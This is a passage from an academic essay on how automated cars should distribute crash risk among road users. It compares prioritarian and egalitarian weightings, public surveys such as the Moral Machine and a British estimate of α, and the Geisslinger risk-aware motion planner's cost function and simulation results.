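The deciders might simply have wanted to avoid responsibility. To check this, the researchers asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among the three decisions according to how moral each was. Half gave the most points to using the draw, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to taking one colleague's pay.

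The researchers then surveyed people in the United States online. In one scenario, an empty self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two on the opposite pavement. Of 389 respondents, 67.6 per cent wanted it to kill the one and 30.6 per cent wanted a random draw, which raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1.5. Another 372 people considered an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two patients, a 50-year-old with a 75 per cent chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85 per cent chance. In this case, 51.1 per cent wanted a random draw.

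None of these cases is quite Diamond's, in which the victims are alike and the toss costs nothing. The hospital case comes closest, since it isn't obvious which patient a utilitarian should save. If nearly a third of people would accept half an extra death for the sake of a draw, support would probably be higher when the draw is free. But two thirds of respondents rejected the draw when the numbers were unequal, which fits Broome's view better than Taurek's. All the respondents were also judging from outside, and Bodenschatz and colleagues leave open what people would want if they might be the victim. (Surveys on how to share everyday traffic risk come in the next section.)

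### Both cyclists or exactly one

In *Equality versus Priority*, Broome describes two prospects that egalitarians and prioritarians must rank differently. In a crash, the first could be a manoeuvre with a 50 per cent chance of hitting two cyclists and a 50 per cent chance of missing both. The second could be a manoeuvre that is certain to hit exactly one of them, with each equally likely to be hit. Under either manoeuvre, each cyclist has a 50 per cent chance of falling from a welfare level of 10 to 2.

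An egalitarian prefers the first manoeuvre, because it leaves the cyclists equally well off whatever happens. With an inequality penalty of β per unit of difference, the first manoeuvre scores 12 and the second 12 − 8β. A prioritarian is indifferent, because each cyclist contributes the same amount to the score under both manoeuvres, whether or not the bad results occur together. With the square-root curve, both manoeuvres score 4.90 ex ante and 4.58 ex post.

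The economist Marc Fleurbaey replies that egalitarians and prioritarians can hold the same ranking for different reasons. A rule he has defended elsewhere shows how this could work here. For each outcome, it finds the level that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. With the square-root curve, the rule ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as the priority formula does. But the first manoeuvre scores 6, the average of 2 and 10, and the second scores 5.24. So a person can give priority to the worse off whenever the outcome is certain and still prefer both-or-neither.

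Broome could answer that such a person is not a prioritarian, since he defines prioritarianism by separability and this rule is not separable. That part of the dispute is only about terminology. More seriously, the rule would prefer both-or-neither even if this raised each cyclist's risk from 50 to 59 per cent. A designer would have to tell both cyclists that the car had put them in more danger so that they would share a fate.

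The priority formula's indifference therefore seems acceptable in a planner, and it is also what an engineer gets by default. A planner that stores a separate risk figure for each road user doesn't record whether two people would be hurt together or one instead of the other, so it cannot distinguish Broome's two prospects. An egalitarian designer would need a model that predicts which harms would occur together or separately, as would a designer with the opposite aim of avoiding crashes with several victims.

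### The same rule in every car

A manufacturer installs the same software in thousands of cars, so it can predict roughly how many cyclists its rule will injure. If 1,000 cyclists each face the 10 per cent risk from the first example, about 100 of them will end up with a welfare of 2, but ex ante weighting still treats all 1,000 according to their expected welfare of 9.2. Not knowing which cyclists will be injured is a poor reason for giving their injuries no extra weight. This is a strong argument for ex post weighting in software that a whole fleet will use.

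But ex post weighting can also miss differences in who bears the risk. Suppose a fleet seriously injures 100 people in a population of 1,000 cyclists and 1,000 drivers. Under one rule all 100 are cyclists, and under another 50 come from each group. Both rules leave 100 people at welfare level 2 and 1,900 at level 10, so ex post weighting ranks them equally.

Ex ante weighting does treat the two rules differently, because the first gives cyclists an expected level of 9.2 and drivers one of 10, while the second gives everyone 9.6. But the effect is small. With the square-root curve, a designer would accept 101 injuries shared equally instead of 100 among cyclists, but not 102.

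Eyal asks whether the concentration of harm matters for its own sake, using the example of a racial minority that is overrepresented among the poor. If only individual outcomes matter, 100 injured cyclists are no worse than 50 injured cyclists and 50 injured drivers. On Broome's theory, the first rule is unfair because people with equal claims get unequal chances, and no curve limits how much that unfairness can count. Harsanyi's point about nature's lottery doesn't help the manufacturer either, because a person who cycles every day isn't put in the cyclist's position by a new random draw each day.

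Goodall's car that keeps closer to small vehicles than to lorries raises the same problem. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) adds that the smaller cars are also cheaper, and that treating every life as equivalent overlooks how unequally people benefit from a risk. It recommends questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk from those who benefit and those who decide. His questions are whether the exposed people gain anything from the risk, whether they had a say, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker profits from exposing them. The answers are mostly unfavourable for a cyclist who never rides in an automated car, and a planner's scores don't include them.

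Scoring each encounter separately is also flawed when encounters repeat, because it can put the risk on the same person every time. Suppose a cyclist and a car passenger meet on 50 mornings, and each time the car can put an expected loss of 0.08 on the cyclist or 0.09 on the passenger. If the planner starts both people at 10 every morning, it chooses the cyclist all 50 times, even with ex ante weighting. If the expected losses add up, the cyclist's expected level falls to 6 and the passenger's stays at 10, for a score of 5.612. Putting the risk on the passenger on 13 of the mornings would give expected levels of 7.04 and 8.83 and a score of 5.625. The curve gives sharing the risk a higher score, but only if the designer applies it to the whole series.

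A car cannot do this by itself because it has no record of whom it encountered yesterday, and few people would want it to keep one. The manufacturer could instead track the risk to each group of road users and change the software when one group's share grows too large.

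## Setting the strength of the weighting from public judgements

A regulator could base its published value of α on public judgements, since the philosophical arguments leave a wide range open and road users have to live with the choice. But α matters only when people end up at different levels of well-being, so a survey can measure it only by asking respondents to compare such people, which most surveys about automated cars don't do.

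### Surveys in which every victim dies

In 2016 Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys about cars that minimise harm. According to Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, participants read a short story in which up to 100 pedestrians suddenly appeared in the path of a car with one or two passengers. The car could kill the pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passengers. Participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passengers when this saved more people than it killed, and their approval grew with the number saved. This approval weakened but did not disappear when they had to imagine themselves or a relative in the car. Yet they were much less willing to buy such a car, a conflict researchers call the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles.

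Two years later, a team that included Bonnefon published the Moral Machine experiment. Visitors to its website from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million judgements about unavoidable crashes, which varied in nine respects, such as the victims' number, age and sex. Worldwide, the three strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group of largely Latin American ones.

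A regulator cannot get α from either project. If everyone starts at 10 and every victim dies, each death lowers the priority formula's score by the same amount. The formula then scores one death as better than five whether α is 0.1 or 0.9, so a regulator cannot use forty million votes for saving the larger group to choose between those values.

The preference for sparing the young doesn't help set the strength of the weighting either, because it fits both maximising total life-years and giving priority to people who have had less life. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out a similar ambiguity. Participants may have spared children because the children seemed vulnerable or because they had not yet had their share of life.

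The Moral Machine also required visitors to choose which group to save. Bigman and Gray ran a smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, that let people ask for equal treatment instead. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review article by a researcher who also works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, reports that the share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent, and that 61.1 per cent preferred to treat all ages equally.

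The corresponding figure for the number of victims is in dispute. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, report that in Bigman and Gray's study 81.6 per cent still wanted to save the larger group and 17.9 per cent preferred equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and thinks they may have swapped the two figures. The American survey by Bodenschatz and colleagues gives some support to Paulo and Kirchmair's general claim, since two thirds of its respondents wanted the car to kill one pedestrian rather than two even when they could choose a random draw. But those respondents were answering a different question, so their answers cannot show whether Bigman and Gray's figures were swapped.

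### Choosing a position in the lane

Krügel's thesis also covers a survey of everyday driving that he carried out with Matthias Uhl among a representative sample of 1,807 people from the German population. Each participant saw a picture of an automated car travelling between two other road users and could slide it left or right in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and red bars showed the probability of a collision with each. The overall probability of a collision was lowest in the middle position.

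Participants kept the car almost exactly midway between the two neighbouring cars when each carried one person. When one car carried more people than the other, participants moved closer to the emptier car, and the shift grew with the difference. They accepted a higher overall chance of a collision so that a collision would be less deadly.

An invented example illustrates that trade. The automated car is empty, with five people in the car on its left and one in the car on its right. In the middle of the lane, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each car on each trip. If a collision kills everyone in the car that is hit, the expected number of deaths is 6 per million trips. Suppose that moving right divides the chance of hitting the fuller car by some factor and multiplies the chance of hitting the emptier one by the same factor. Expected deaths fall to a minimum of 4.47 per million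 trips when the factor is about 2.24. But expected collisions rise from 2 to 2.68 per million trips, and the person travelling alone runs five times the risk of each person in the fuller car.

The German participants therefore did not minimise the number of collisions. They moved in the direction that reduces expected deaths, but we cannot conclude that they minimised total risk, since they could hardly have worked out the best position from a pair of red bars. They also gave up equal risk for each person, which would have required staying in the middle in this example.

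The social dilemma seemed to disappear when participants had to imagine sitting in the automated car themselves. They put the car in much the same places, although the middle was the safest position for them too. Misunderstanding doesn't explain their choices, because 92 per cent of the 108 people in a follow-up study knew where their own risk was lowest.

One likely reason is that generosity adds little to a passenger's own risk here. In the invented example, a passenger in the automated car who wanted the fewest deaths overall would accept a rise in their own risk from 2 to about 2.3 per million, whereas Bonnefon's participants had to accept certain death. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody had to imagine being the person alone in the emptier car, who bears most of the extra risk.

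*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to eight countries and almost 11,000 participants. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of accidents against their probability instead of minimising accidents, and the social dilemma disappeared. Answers differed far less between countries than one might expect from the cultural differences in the Moral Machine.

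The German participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference could have been chance (p = 0.088). In the larger study, participants in no country gave cyclists a bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify. This suggests that people don't favour cyclists merely for being cyclists, but it is weak evidence about whether they would give extra weight to a badly injured person's last few units of well-being.

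### A British estimate of α

The most direct evidence on α comes from research outside traffic. For *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents rated their own satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then said how important it is to raise another person's satisfaction by one point from different starting points. Layard and Oparina fixed the value of a move from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents gave each higher step a value between 0 and 100.

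| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

If these values apply to the running example, edging over is preferable even without a formula. Compared with braking, it keeps the cyclist at 5 instead of 2, a gain of 100 + 83 + 80 = 263, but lowers the passenger from 10 to 6, a loss of 49 + 50 + 60 + 69 = 228. Crossing over would gain the cyclist only another 72, and the oncoming driver would lose 228.

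To get α, Layard and Oparina used the priority formula's implication that a small gain at level *w* counts in proportion to *w*^−α. Taking logarithms gives

log(value) = constant − α × log(*w*),

so α is how steeply the line falls. They fitted this line to the seven steps that respondents had valued themselves and got an α of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. This is very close to the square-root curve. With α at 0.48, each person's level contributes *w*^0.52 to the score, and the totals are 8.06 for braking, 8.16 for edging over and 7.62 for crossing over. The plain total favours braking, so the British figure changes the decision. It does so narrowly: if edging over cost the passenger 4.5 units instead of 4, the car would brake.

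The choice switches between braking and edging over at an α of about 0.34. The table shows whether some of the survey's other estimates fall above or below this value.

| Estimate | α | Choice in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, main estimate | 0.48 | Edge over |
| Including the fixed first step | 0.39 | Edge over |
| Based on mean instead of median answers | 0.62 | Edge over |
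| Aged 55 or over | 0.36 | Edge over |
| Own life satisfaction of 8 | 0.32 | Brake in lane |
| Own life satisfaction of 10 | 0.14 | Brake in lane |
| Widowed | 0.17 | Brake in lane |
| Questions made complete sense | 0.61 | Edge over |
| Questions made no sense at all | −0.10 | Brake in lane |

The result holds under different statistical methods but depends on who answers. About 30 per cent of respondents rated their own lives at 8 or higher. The estimates for these groups all favour braking, though 0.32 and 0.36 are too close to the threshold to be strong evidence.

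The last two rows are the most worrying. One respondent in five said that the questions made no sense at all, and people who struggled tended to give every step the same value, which pulls α towards zero. Layard and Oparina infer that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. They may be right, but a convinced utilitarian would also give every step the same value, and might well say that a question about which points matter more made no sense. Leaving out such respondents would therefore remove a real opinion as well as confused answers. The design of the question may also have raised α. It put the lowest step at the top of the scale, so anyone who wanted to use the rest of the scale had to give lower values to the steps for people who were better off.

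A method based on gambles gives a much higher α. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth over 50 in the British survey but only between 2 and 13 in the gambles. In the priority formula, a value of 2 corresponds to an α of roughly 3.3, and a value of 13 to roughly 1.8. Research on income shows a similar gap. When people judge a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, their answers usually imply an α between 0.1 and 0.5, while choices between whole societies imply an α from 1 to over 3.

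Gambles may not measure the same thing, since someone who refuses one may simply be cautious. Broome's doubt about priority applies to the rating question too. A respondent who gives 100 to the lowest step and 49 to the highest may think only that the first improvement makes a bigger difference to a person's life. Layard and Oparina assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced and cite some evidence, such as that people's repeated answers vary by similar amounts all along the scale. A designer can apply the curve to life-satisfaction scores in either case, but the answers don't establish that 0.48 measures the public's concern for equality.

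### From life satisfaction to a crash

Even a perfect estimate for welfare policy might be wrong for a car. The most basic problem is that the threshold of 0.34 depends on where the scale starts, so a manufacturer could raise everyone's score by 10 points, use the British figure of 0.48, and still have the car brake. That figure comes from a scale on which 0 means "not at all satisfied" with life, and it has no clear meaning for injury grades or for a planner's probability of serious injury.

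That scale has no point for death. Layard and Oparina started at level 2 because very few people report anything lower, so respondents never valued the steps below it. If a designer puts death at 0 and uses an α of 0.48, a fall from 10 to 0 counts 1.76 times as much as a fall from 10 to 2, compared with 1.25 times under the plain total. No respondent was asked about that ratio, but a planner would use it whenever it had to choose between a death and serious injuries.

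The survey question was also about helping. Respondents considered public money that could go to people at different levels, and a person who missed out stayed where they were. In the crash, the car spares the cyclist by injuring a passenger who would otherwise have been unhurt. Someone could value the cyclist's gain at 263 and the passenger's loss at 228, and still object to causing the loss. Anyone who thinks doing harm is morally different from failing to help will want a margin larger than 35 before the car edges over.

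In the survey, level 2 describes someone deeply dissatisfied with life, perhaps after years of poverty or illness, whereas the cyclist was at 10 a moment before the crash. If respondents favoured people at 2 because their lives had gone badly, their answers don't support extra weight for someone who is worse off only because of the crash.

Finally, the improvements that respondents valued were certain to happen, so their answers don't show whether a designer should apply the curve before or after averaging over possible outcomes. At the tiny probabilities involved in ordinary driving, that choice matters more than whether α is 0.4 or 0.6.

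### A goal function built from choices

Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, wants surveys to supply much more than one number. The thesis develops an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores the possible results of a manoeuvre on several moral attributes and weights each attribute by how much it matters to the public. In its simplest form the function is

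*U*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ(*x*)),

where *A*ᵢ(*x*) is the level of attribute *i* in outcome *x*, *u*ᵢ converts that level into a value, and *w*ᵢ is a weight for the attribute (not a person's well-being, as earlier). Gros calls the approach Augmented Utilitarianism, because the score can include matters such as legality and responsibility as well as harm. New surveys would update the weights as opinions change.

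Gros and colleagues started with the attributes. They adapted a list from medical ethics and asked 100 participants to rate how relevant each item was in a series of traffic scenarios. Participants could also propose additions, and they suggested environmental harm and energy efficiency.

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) derived the weights from a choice experiment with 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students. In each of 24 written dilemmas, participants chose one of two actions for the car, or neither. The descriptions covered six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had already had, whether the car broke the law, and environmental harm. The researchers then estimated the weights that best predicted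 the choices, using a model in which a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7.

The resulting function works in two stages:

1. If one option involves at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful one.
2. If both options fall into the same group, the car takes the one with the higher weighted score. There is one set of weights for serious cases and another for mild ones.

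Gros and colleagues based the first stage on a pilot study with ten participants, not on the main experiment, where no dilemma mixed the two groups. The rule is sensible when outcomes are certain, but a real planner would also need a threshold for how likely serious injury must be to put an option in the worse group.

The second stage can give alarming results. In serious cases, a severe injury has a weight of 0.455 and a death −0.697, a difference of 1.15 points. A severe breach of traffic law lowers an option's score by 1.87. If two options are otherwise alike, killing someone lawfully would score higher than seriously injuring someone through a severe breach of the law. Participants may not have meant this. They were comparing six attributes at once in a written table, and a model that adds up separate weights can produce rankings that few people would endorse if they saw them. In cross-validation,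 the model predicted 63.8 per cent of choices correctly. Since participants rarely chose neither action, guessing would have got about half of them right.

Gros and colleagues present their work as a demonstration that the method is feasible. A larger and more varied sample would improve the weights but would not supply α, because none of the six attributes is the number of people hurt or how the harm is divided among them. The function therefore cannot represent the difference between (2, 10, 10) and (5, 6, 10). The method seems well suited to another experiment that adds these attributes.

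People's ratings also depend on how the scenarios are presented. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed simple drawings of traffic scenarios to 103 participants and animated versions to another 101. Both groups rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5. In low-risk scenarios, the group that saw animations rated avoiding damage to the car lower than the group that saw drawings (3.1 versus 3.8) and physical harm higher (3.77 versus 3.58). In high-risk scenarios, the animation group rated a pedestrian's responsibility higher (3.55 versus 3.12).

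Gros and colleagues conclude that animation made people more utilitarian. That fits people's lower concern for the car and greater concern for injuries, but not their greater attention to responsibility, at least if a utilitarian cares only about total harm. The researchers tested the two groups about a year apart, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the animation. Even so, a manufacturer who built a goal function from written dilemmas should expect somewhat different weights from a video survey, and would have no obvious reason to treat either set as the public's real opinion.

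### Whether public opinion should count

John Harris, the philosopher who devised the survival lottery, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he divides the reasoning he finds in the Moral Machine into four steps and argues that each one fails. Researchers first find out what the public prefers, then claim popular acceptance for cars that follow those preferences. They next treat this acceptance as a moral licence, and finally as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle.

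Inferring that a weighting is permissible because the public agrees on it is the weakest step in the argument. A majority of respondents cannot consent on behalf of the person the car will hit, and the problem is worse because the surveys mostly ask people to judge as observers or passengers. Krügel collects further objections from the literature. Nyholm points out that a survey counts preferences without assessing the arguments for them, as ethics requires. The preferences may also be racist, and most respondents have hardly any experience of automated cars and may change their minds once they do. Krügel defends surveys on the grounds that citizens take part in traffic and should have a say in which distributions of risk are acceptable. That is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't show that the most popular answer is right.

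Paulo and Kirchmair want to use public opinion only after filtering it. According to Hölzer, they start from collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method by Julian Savulescu and colleagues. Researchers first discard preferences that reflect bias or bad survey design, such as those that disappear once respondents can choose equal treatment. The more a policy agrees with the remaining preferences and with established moral theories, the stronger the case for it. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

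Age is an example of how the filter works. The surveys conflict on whether age should count, and so do moral theories, since a Kantian would reject any distinction based on personal features and a utilitarian might not. The question is then settled by the right not to suffer discrimination, so the car does not take age into account.

Hölzer welcomes the proposal but finds gaps in it. Paulo and Kirchmair do not explain how to balance preferences against theories when they conflict. Human rights may also add little beyond the moral theories, and they can rule out a policy without identifying the best of those that remain.

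This last gap matters most for α. Filtering works well against preferences about status or age, which not all of the Moral Machine's creators regarded as a guide to policy. Bonnefon has said that the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to guide policy. But the priority formula doesn't depend on who people are, whatever the value of α, so a ban on discrimination gives no reason to choose 0.48 over 0.2 or 2. Moral theories also differ on the value, which leaves the choice to public judgement, and that depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

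In the running example, a regulator can accept that, because the ratings and the gambles both favour edging over. If edging over left the passenger at 5 instead of 6, the ratings would favour braking, but the gambles would still favour edging over. The regulator would then need a reason to trust one method over the other, which another opinion poll could not provide.

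## Putting the weighted rule into a driving system and testing it

A regulator who has chosen a weighting still needs software that can apply it many times a second. The Munich planner of Geisslinger and colleagues scores each path with a weighted sum of four terms: the plain total, an inequality penalty, a version of maximin and a discount for people who caused the danger. It does not use α or the priority formula.

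### Which paths the planner may choose

The planner sorts its candidate paths into four validity levels before scoring them. From lowest to highest, the levels are paths the car physically cannot drive, paths that lead to a collision, paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. The car exceeds that maximum only when it has no valid path.

At each moment along a path, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm to a road user, and the highest result is the path's risk to that road user. For the automated car itself, the planner combines the risks of all the car's possible collisions. For everyone else, it includes only the risk of a collision with the car, because it cannot determine what other dangers they face.

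*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks approaching in the other lane. Without a ceiling, the car overtakes because the time saved outweighs the risk in its cost function. With a ceiling of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no rule about overtaking. This works only if the car plans far enough ahead. With a planning horizon of one second instead of two, it may start to overtake before it can estimate the danger.

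A ceiling limits the risk of each plan separately, so risk can still add up over a journey. With a ceiling of one in 100,000, a car that stayed at that level for an hour, through 1,800 successive two-second plans, would have about a 1.8 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone in that hour.

### The four terms of the cost function

The risk cost of a path is

*J* = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R.

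The weights *w* are for the designer to choose. The terms are:

- *J*_B, the average risk across all road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. If the same people are present whichever path the car takes, it ranks paths in the same order as total risk.
- *J*_E, the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
- *J*_M, the greatest harm that a collision would do to anyone, however unlikely the collision. The planner raises this harm to a power γ of at least 1.
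- *J*_R, the responsibility discount, which adds up each person's risk multiplied by a number *r* between 0 and 1 for how far that person is responsible for the danger.

One version of the preprint misprints the last term as *w*_B *J*_B, which would cancel the first term and remove average risk from the formula. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has the correct term.

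The 2023 paper leaves the weights open and tests the planner with equal ones. For the thesis, Geisslinger ran an online survey to find better values. Each of its nine questions offered two options, which gave two people different probabilities of a collision and different amounts of harm. From the 247 usable sets of answers, Geisslinger calculated mean weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for differences and 0.35 for the greatest harm. For 80.6 per cent of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, whereas random answers would fit only about 7 per cent of the time. So the formula describes most of these people's judgements quite well. But they disagreed widely about the weights, and Geisslinger describes the average as a compromise rather than a consensus. The sample was also 80 per cent men.

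We score the running example by dividing each harm by 10, treating every collision as certain, setting γ to 1 and leaving out responsibility. The last row is an extra manoeuvre that leaves all three people at level 5.

| Manoeuvre | Average risk | Average difference | Greatest harm | Cost, equal weights of 1 | Cost, survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.49 |
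| Edge over | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| Cross over | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Everyone at 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The car crosses over with both sets of weights, though the result is close with the survey weights. Under the priority formula, it crosses over only when α exceeds about 4.26, so in this example the planner protects the worst-off person much more strongly than the formula would with the British estimate of 0.48.

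Suppose the designer sets the weight on average risk to 1 and gives the next two terms the same weight *w*. The car then brakes if *w* is below about 0.07, edges over if *w* is between 0.07 and 0.23, and crosses over if *w* is higher. Someone who wants the car to edge over can be quite unsure about α, but has much less room for error with *w*.

The exponent γ also affects the car's choice. The probability of a collision is usually tiny, and it reduces the first two terms but not the greatest harm, so Geisslinger chose γ by experiment to bring the greatest-harm term into a similar range. With the survey weights, the car crosses over when γ is 1 but edges over once γ reaches about 4. Adjusting γ for technical reasons can therefore reverse a choice that seemed to come from the public.

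Road users who are safe whatever the car does can still change which manoeuvre it chooses. At *w* = 0.05, the car in the running example brakes, but it edges over if four such road users are added. Averaging makes the first two terms smaller as the number of road users grows, while the greatest harm stays the same. The worst-off person therefore gets more weight on a busy street than on an empty one, and it's hard to think of a moral reason for this.

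### Levelling down in a working formula

If crossing over is impossible, the car can brake, edge over or leave everyone at 5. With equal weights, leaving everyone at 5 has a penalty of 1.00 and edging over has a penalty of 1.13, so the planner chooses to level down and leaves everyone at 5. Compared with edging over, this lowers the passenger from 6 to 5 and the oncoming driver from 10 to 5 without helping the cyclist, who is at 5 either way.

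The problem is not specific to these numbers. Suppose there are *n* road users, and the one at lowest risk suffers a small extra risk δ. Average risk rises by δ/*n*. That person's difference from each of the other *n* − 1 people shrinks by δ, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the average difference falls by 2δ/*n*. If the greatest harm stays the same, the cost changes by

(*w*_B − 2*w*_E) × δ/*n*.

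This is negative whenever *w*_E is more than half of *w*_B, however many road users there are. The planner then gets a better score for endangering the safest road user, even if nobody else becomes safer.

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2023 tests, which puts *w*_E above this limit. The survey weights are well within it, and with them the planner ranks edging over ahead of leaving everyone at 5. A regulator could therefore prevent levelling down by requiring *w*_E to be at most half of *w*_B. The planner could also discard any path that is worse for someone than another candidate and better for nobody. This would prevent levelling down with any weights, but the car could still injure the driver badly to spare the cyclist a scratch.

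Geisslinger recognises an extreme form of the problem. If paths are scored on differences alone, one that is certain to do two people the greatest possible harm beats one that gives a single person a 10 per cent chance of slight harm. Geisslinger takes this as a reason not to use the equality principle alone. Adding the other two terms fixes this case, but with equal weights it does not fix the milder one in the table.

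### The discount for responsibility

To decide who is responsible, the planner works out the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a possible collision lies outside a road user's area, the planner counts it as that road user's responsibility. Motor vehicles also get a small *r* because of the danger their mass creates, and so does a vehicle that would run into another from behind. How large *r* should be for each kind of violation remains open.

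Responsibility reduces a person's weight only in the average-risk term. In the running example, using the formula above and the survey weights, the car edges over instead of crossing over once the cyclist's *r* exceeds about 0.42, and it brakes once *r* exceeds about 0.70. With equal weights, no permitted discount to the cyclist's weight changes the car's choice.

As printed in the preprint, the discount is too strong, because the average-risk term divides each person's risk by the number of road users and the discount does not. With three road users, the two terms together multiply a person's risk by *w*_B × (1/3 − *r*). If *r* is above a third, this factor is negative, and the two terms favor increasing that person's risk, though the other terms may outweigh them. Geisslinger and colleagues meant to prevent this by giving the discount the same weight as average risk, so that the car would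 never try to endanger a responsible person without any benefit.

The thesis corrects the formula by also dividing the discount by the number of road users. With this correction, no permitted discount for the cyclist changes the choice in the running example under either set of weights. This solves the problem for average risk, but the equality term reintroduces it. If the responsible person is also the one at lowest risk, the sign of the change in cost from raising their risk depends on *w*_B(1 − *r*) − 2*w*_E. With the survey weights, this is negative once *r* exceeds about 0.55. The planner could then have a slight reason to endanger a pedestrian who had jumped a red light and almost reached the pavement.

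Responsibility is also hard to judge from one car's sensors. Geisslinger describes a vehicle that appears to be at fault when it is reacting to another vehicle outside the automated car's range. The 2023 paper accepts Kauppinen's point that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing from an attacker, but the software treats both cases alike.

### Kirchmair and Paulo's criticism

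Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, Kirchmair and Paulo object that Geisslinger and colleagues took some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles may directly conflict in some scenarios.

The maximin term takes Rawls's principle out of context. Rawls wanted it to govern how a society's institutions distribute goods such as income and wealth. The planner applies it to a single manoeuvre, without regard to probability. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the first option causes two people certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5, and the second gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1. The maximin term favours the first option, although its total risk is 1.1, compared with 1 for the second.

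The conflict between principles seems less damaging. If they always agreed, the planner would need only one of them. In a thesis submitted a few months after the criticism appeared, Geisslinger argues that each principle goes wrong when used alone, which is why the planner combines them. He also presents the planner as an improvement on existing software, not as a perfect solution. This is a reasonable defence of combining principles, but the moral outcome then depends mostly on the choice of weights. With equal weights, the planner leaves everyone at 5 instead of edging over. Only the equality principle favours this choice, since edging over would lower the average risk and the greatest harm is the same either way.

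### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the automated car's own risk, and a standard one, which does not score risk. They used 2,000 scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others hand-made to be dangerous. Among the hundred highest risks in each group, their planner with equal weights produced risks to the car similar to those under the selfish planner, but considerably lower risks to others, especially to vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others with no vehicle body to protect them).

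The thesis repeats the comparison with the survey weights and tests three of the principles separately. The table shows the total estimated harm from all simulated collisions. Each collision contributes up to 1 per person, so the totals are roughly the expected numbers of serious injuries. The figures for people in other vehicles are those for all third parties minus those for vulnerable road users.

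| Planner | Automated car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Differences only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the survey weights cut harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91, more than half. But harm rises by 0.51 for people in the automated car and by 1.07 for people in other vehicles. People in other vehicles therefore bear about twice as much of the extra harm, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift from vulnerable road users to the automated car.

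The planner that minimises average risk alone cuts harm to vulnerable road users by 1.83 compared with the selfish planner. Adding the terms for differences and greatest harm cuts it by another 0.08 but raises harm to everyone else by 0.39, and a single collision could account for either change. Nearly all of the improvement for vulnerable road users therefore comes from counting their risk at all. The simulation strongly supports scoring everyone's risk, but provides hardly any support for the extra weighting at the survey's values.

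A much stronger weighting does protect vulnerable road users, but it increases harm to everyone else by much more. Compared with scoring average risk alone, scoring differences in risk alone reduces vulnerable road users' harm by 0.69 and raises everyone else's by 6.03, mostly in the automated car.

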